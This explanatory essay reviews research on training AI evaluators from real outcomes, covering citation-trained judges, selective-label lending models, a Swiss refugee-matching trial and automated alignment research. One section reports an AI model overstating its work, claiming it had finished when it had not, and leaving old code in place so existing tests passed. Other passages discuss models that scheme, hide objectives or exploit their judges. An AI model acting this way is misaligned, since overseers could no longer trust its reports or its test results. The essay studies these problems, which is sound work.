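Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea, also as a title and abstract. For each of 4,000 papers, the model wrote several ideas, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat five of seven others would get 0.71.

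The researchers tested Scientific Thinker against its starting model by giving both the same 200 papers. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which model's idea had more potential impact. The researchers ran a second test on 200 papers published after the training papers. As a control, they trained another copy of the starting model using a judge that had not learned from citations. The table shows how often each 30-billion-parameter version beat the starting model.

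| Judge used in training | Papers from the training period | Later papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time. Optimising against the untrained language-model judge therefore produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement in the first test and 20.5 of the 33 points in the second, so most of the gain required no record of outcomes. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5 and 12.5 points. With 200 papers per test, these differences are roughly two and three times their standard errors, so the citation-trained judge was probably a better source of rewards than the untrained one.

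It is less clear why optimising against a citation-trained judge helps. Citation training also makes a judge more consistent when the order of two papers changes, and steadier rewards might help even if the judge had learned nothing about which ideas succeed. A control judge trained only to be consistent would separate these explanations.

More importantly, no one carried out the ideas. Language models decided the winners, and they may favour the same features as the judge, such as ambitious claims. The judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, whose authors had to do the work they describe, while Scientific Thinker can describe any project without carrying it out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may not reflect real impact and suggest carrying out some of the ideas. The experiment shows that outcome training led the model to propose ideas that other language models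 prefer, but not that those ideas would lead to better research.

### When the evaluator chooses its own training data

A funder would normally retrain its evaluator as new results arrive. But if the funder used the evaluator to help choose which projects to fund, the evaluator also influenced which results exist.

In performative prediction, using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan may make that person's finances worse. Earlier work showed that if people respond only mildly to the model, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can fail when outcomes exist only for accepted cases.

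Their simplest example needs no change in the population. In terms of loans, suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. Raising θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for group B and lowers it by the same amount for group A. At θ = 0, the model predicts 50% for both.

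If the model is trained on everyone's results, the best available setting is θ = 0, because any higher value would be wrong about the 90% of people in group A. But suppose the bank starts with θ slightly above zero and lends only to people with at least a 50% predicted chance of repayment. It then lends only to group B, and all of them repay. Retraining on these results pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now predicts that 99.3% of group B and 0.7% of group A will repay, and nothing in the bank's new records contradicts this.

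This model is unrealistically rigid, since it can't predict that both groups will repay. A flexible model could avoid this mistake, but it would still have no results from group A to learn from.

The proposed remedy uses real results for accepted cases and worst-case bounds for rejected ones. To narrow the range between the bounds, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar chances of success:

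lowest rate = rate among accepted cases − L × distance

highest rate = rate among accepted cases + L × distance

The distance measures how different the rejected case is from the accepted ones, and L is the most the success rate can change per unit of distance. Suppose projects that reviewers scored at 60 succeed half the time, and L is 1 percentage point per point of score. A rejected project with a score of 50 then has a 40% to 60% chance of success. Results from projects that earlier versions of the evaluator accepted can narrow this range.

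In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method stayed closer to a model that had everyone's results than any alternative tested, including retraining only on accepted applicants. The main experiments assumed that L was known, but a bank with a fixed cutoff can't learn L from accepted cases alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated L from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The method also guarantees only that the model stays within some distance of the stable model, and the stable model may itself be far from the best.

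### Judges that go out of date

An evaluator can also get worse because the options change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to identify which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct. They trained some judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

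Every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. This drop could mean that the judges were out of date, or only that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Training on the newer answers raised accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the judges were at least partly out of date. The retrained judges were also nearly as accurate as the old ones on the older answers, and sometimes more accurate. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers gave most of the benefit of training a new judge from scratch.

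Mathematics problems have known answers, so Singh and colleagues could label new training data immediately. If applicants start writing proposals with a new AI system, the funder has to wait years to learn how those projects turn out. In the meantime, it could ask reviewers to check a sample of recent proposals and see whether they disagree with the evaluator more than they used to.

### Checking the options the evaluator prefers

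Overrated options collect at the top of the list, so the funder should compare forecasts with results there as well as across all projects. Suppose the evaluator gave its 50 top-rated projects an average 70% chance of success, and 28 of them (56%) succeeded. If the forecasts were accurate, there would be 28 or fewer successes only about one time in 40, so the funder should lower its expectations and add these results to the training data.

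Old records can sometimes provide such a check. In response to the criticism from Bastani and colleagues, the refugee algorithm's developers looked at US refugees whom a resettlement agency had sent, largely by chance, where the algorithm would have sent them. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had predicted a 13.2-point gain in employment, and that the estimate from weighting these refugees' actual results was 14.2 points. With newer data and models, the figures were 8.4 and 4.3. The developers found no evidence that the model's predictions were inflated. However, the 95% ranges for the weighted estimates ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points and from −7.0 to 15.7, so the check could have missed a large exaggeration.

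There is less evidence for limiting how hard anyone optimises against the evaluator. In the example with misleading proposals, choosing from 10 was better than choosing from 100, but the best number depends on how common such proposals are, which the funder doesn't know. Liu and colleagues' chatbots would have been better if training had stopped when their quality peaked, but finding that point requires a trustworthy measure of quality. A funder can at least use the evaluator to draw up a long shortlist and leave the final choice to its committee. The funder can also prevent applicants from testing drafts on the evaluator until the score goes up.

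Making some decisions at random, as in the lottery for declined proposals, protects against self-selected data. If the bank in the two-group example lent to a random tenth of group A and counted each of those loans ten times, retraining would bring θ back to zero.

### A trial with 2,000 refugee cases

The most direct test of an evaluator is to choose at random which decisions use it, then compare the results with those of the other decisions. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with the Swiss authority that assigns refugees to cantons, the country's regions, and reported it in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. From January 2020 to June 2023, a random half of about 2,000 cases (individuals or families) received a canton recommendation from the algorithm. The other half received a recommendation drawn at random under the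 same rules. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had, and the officers could overrule it.

Each group had its own identical set of places, so the algorithm could succeed only by matching people to places better, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

| Cases | Share of months in work, without the algorithm | Effect of the algorithm (points) | 95% range |
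| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, 2020–2023 | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2022–2023 only | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

The algorithm therefore raised employment over the first three years by about 10%. In 2019, the Immigration Policy Lab, which developed the algorithm, said that in a backtest on a Swiss sample it would have raised employment from 15% to 26%, a gain of 73%. A government that had budgeted for that gain would have got much less. But the two figures measure employment differently, and the trial's strict quotas left the algorithm less room to improve placements, so overoptimistic modelling doesn't explain the whole difference.

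The trial also suggests that an algorithm can lose its effect when its training data goes out of date. The algorithm was trained on records from before the COVID-19 pandemic, and it had no detectable effect on refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. Its effect appeared once the job market had largely returned to normal. The researchers had warned in advance that the pandemic might disrupt the predictions, but they hadn't planned this comparison between years, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

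A funder could run a similar trial by randomly dividing each year's proposals into two groups with equal budgets. The committee would decide one group as usual and use the evaluator for the other. The funder would then count the successes in each group, and wouldn't need outcomes for declined proposals because it would be comparing two ways of spending the same amount of money. This would be a harder test than the Swiss one, because the evaluator would have to outperform a committee that had interviewed the applicants rather than a random draw.

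The Swiss trial began in January 2020, and its results came out in September 2026. Even with 2,000 cases, the overall effect was barely distinguishable from zero. A funder with only 200 grants in each group would probably have to run such a trial for many years or share it with other funders.

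## Decisions about AI safety, where outcomes may come too late

The research funder can wait years for its results, and its mistakes waste only time and money. AI developers would like evaluators for some decisions where they can't wait that long and mistakes could do more harm. They already use models to do research and give advice, often on questions where people can't check the answers well. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement, notes that AI agents can now search the literature, run experiments and write reports, but people still judge which experiments are worth running.

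Much of the demand for AI evaluators comes from AI safety, because many AI companies plan to have models take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes research that experiments or mathematics can test from conceptual research, such as arguments about how future AI systems will behave. People evaluate conceptual research mostly by thinking about it, and Carlsmith thinks they have a much weaker record at this than at science. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, add that models are also typically worse at conceptual research, because their training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback.

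### Work that looks better than it is

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described working with AI models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, and reported that the models often overstated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on work that a program couldn't easily check.

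In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing any of the new code. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

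Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. Runs that cheated tended to achieve less while looking better, so the reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of real progress. Greenblatt suspects the behaviour comes from training in which graders reward work that looks good on tasks they can't check properly. An evaluator trained on the same kind of approval would have the same weakness.

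Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be little easier than producing it. These observations come from one researcher's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt expects the problems to show up less in ordinary programming work.

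### The case for learning from later results

A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post argues that much of this work is hard to check only for now. Nobody can say today whether a strategy memo is right, but in six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Developers could collect these results, for instance by having a model suggest checking back in six weeks to see which advice worked.

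Old research decisions can also supply data. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments, which had taken more than 171,000 H100 GPU-hours. Giving language models knowledge from past experiments improved their predictions for unseen experiments in the same setting, raising the rank correlation with the actual results by 0.27. When the models helped choose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with knowledge from the same setting than without it, and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings. These experiments have measurable results, so they are among the easiest parts of research to evaluate.

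The commenter adds that models can learn calibration, which would at least let them flag questions that need more work. The forecasting experiments support this. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that better calibration carried over to a scientific field left out of training, but the ability to tell stronger claims from weaker ones did not.

But the commenter also says that two years may not be enough to show whether an alignment research agenda is any good, or whether a claim about a model's inner workings makes conceptual sense, because experts disagree and no later event settles the question. The commenter thinks most of the work Greenblatt worries about handing over to AI is of this kind.

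Training on outcomes could still help with such questions if it taught a model to reason well in general. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) proposes training models on questions where people have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect enrolment, and grading how well they update on evidence. People wouldn't need to know the right answer, only to recognize good ways of looking for it. The proposal depends on the models being roughly honest to begin with. A model that has learned to seek approval could do well on the graded questions and then tell people what they want to hear on the ungraded ones.

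There is some evidence that good reasoning has recognizable features. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 55,463 written explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 features, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complex situation. It then fitted a formula that combined these features to predict accuracy. The formula's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. In a separate study of forecasts made after the language model's training data ended, the same formula's correlations were 0.16 and 0.46.

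A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so the formula is a weak guide to the accuracy of any one forecast. It is also better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. On the explanations that people had also rated, the formula predicted accuracy better than their ratings did (0.23 against 0.07 for single forecasts). People gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A developer could apply the formula to an argument about an open question, but Karvetski and colleagues tested it only on questions that had resolved.

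### Judgements that have to be right the first time

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), makes the opposing case. It focuses on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this assessment could still be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

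Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes the mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. A developer that overestimates a model's safety may not be able to correct its mistake in time, because it could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, and the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

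Errors can also be shared. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rest on the same unknown assumption. To put numbers on this, suppose the model is as likely as not to be scheming before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the final odds are 1 to 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless:

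chance of scheming = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

The risk is about 50 times higher, even though no paper has overstated its result. AI researchers may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same training.

Reviewers may not notice such errors. If developers train models on human feedback, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. Models also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

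Training on outcomes avoids human feedback, but what the model learns has to transfer from tasks with known outcomes to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues consider a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict the wrong thing. And if nobody can grade the new experiments, there is no direct way to measure whether the skill transferred.

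Most of these problems affect human researchers too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that AI research makes the problems worse but don't measure by how much. Their argument is strongest for the final decision to deploy a very capable model and much weaker for the many smaller decisions that come before it.

### Which safety decisions produce usable results

Whether an evaluator can learn from outcomes depends on when a result arrives and whether people could recover from a mistake.

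| Example of a decision | When the result arrives | Cost of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two training changes to try in order to reduce cheating on coding tasks | Days or weeks | Wasted computing time |
| Which project on monitoring AI systems to fund | Years | Lost time and money |
| Which account of what it means for a model to "believe" something to use in honesty tests | Possibly never | Tests that measure the wrong thing |
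| Whether to deploy a very capable model on the basis of a safety assessment | Possibly only once harm has begun | Possibly irreversible |

Outcome training suits the choice between training changes, because a developer can make that choice hundreds of times and see what happens. Deciding whether to fund a monitoring project is harder for the same reason as the funder's decisions, since some outcome labels arrive late and others are missing. The question about belief has no outcome to train on.

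Deployment decisions will produce a misleading record. It can contain only failures that people survived, mostly involving weaker models, and even a long run of safe deployments is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A deployment labeled a success may also be labeled wrongly, because a model that hides its objectives would look like a success until it acted on them.

Developers can limit the harm from some bad deployment decisions by testing a weaker model first or giving a new one to a few users with limited access. These trials produce results early enough to act on. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably test their methods only on models less capable than they are, and bad behaviour in those models is often easy to catch. The results may not show how a method will work on stronger models.

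### Training on expert judgement instead

A developer can train an evaluator on what experts think when no outcome will come. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings collected for this purpose. Experts read a short text and a critique of it, then rate the critique from 0 to 1. They don't have to settle questions such as whether utilitarianism is true, and people on both sides of such a debate can often agree that an objection is good.

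One text gives an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this critique between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

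*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach these ratings to Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The researchers measured its ranking error. If the model puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, the error is the difference between their expert ratings, and otherwise it is zero. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. Training reduced the test error every time and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. For one of the five splits, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training data, and twelve passes on just 262 critiques reduced it to 0.0532.

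Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques that sounded good. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below. The untrained model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or above, while the trained model scored none of them that high. This is close to the problem Greenblatt describes. The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it wasn't relying only on exact wording, though it might have learned to distrust the style of model-written text.

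However, the judge has learned to match particular people's ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique in the dataset. If Cooper and the other experts share a mistaken view, a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would copy it, just as an evaluator trained on reviewers' scores copies the reviewers. The researchers also expect a model trained to get high scores from the judge to find ways to exploit it.

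Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way of limiting that exploitation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project, using about 300 real project proposals for training. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. The method repeats a cycle:

1. Train Haiku to write plans that a cheaper evaluator, based on Haiku itself, scores highly.
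2. Pause and have the expert write detailed feedback on some of the new plans.
3. Update the evaluator with this feedback, then continue training.

Ye and Benton compared the results with training Haiku directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 gradings and raised its average score by 18 points. Fine-tuning the evaluator on the expert's feedback produced the same gain with a tenth as many gradings. Only putting the feedback into the evaluator's prompt produced about 35% of that gain with a thirtieth as many. This was no better than the 39% Haiku gained when they used the evaluator without expert feedback and stopped training at the best moment.

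Even a tenth as many gradings would be a lot of work for people. The version that achieved the full gain for Haiku with the fewest gradings started with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert spent ten minutes on each plan, the first batch alone would take 500 hours. The experiment also can't show whether the plans were good, because another model scored them and nobody carried them out.

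### The missing test of transfer

No published study appears to have trained an evaluator on resolved outcomes and then tested whether the training improved its judgment of unresolved conceptual questions. The case for using such evaluators on those questions therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Researchers haven't tested some much easier kinds of transfer either. Xu notes that one forecasting model, trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news, hasn't yet been tried with real money or in a tournament against experts. The limited evidence on related skills isn't encouraging. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models good at scientific reasoning aren't reliably good at scientific forecasting.

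Studies of people have the same problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity and about questions that would resolve sooner. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust one group over the other on the long-term risks.

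A first test on models would take few resources. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) had models rate the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset before and after an unrelated kind of training, using the same prompt both times. Researchers could do the same with a forecasting model such as the one Turtel and colleagues trained, whose weights are public, and add a copy trained on shuffled outcomes as a control. They could also check whether the model's answers to open questions had become more consistent. Cooper and colleagues already test whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which is wrong whatever the answer turns out to be. Closer agreement with experts or fewer contradictions would be an improvement, but neither would prove that the model's conclusions were true.

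Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, since these have known answers. Clymer proposes withholding alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it a model can rediscover. But current models were probably trained on that research, and models trained only on older text are still far too weak to attempt the task. Problems solved in the past few months avoid this difficulty, but they are by definition problems that someone could solve and check quickly. An evaluator could do well on all of them and still be unreliable on questions that have stayed open for decades.
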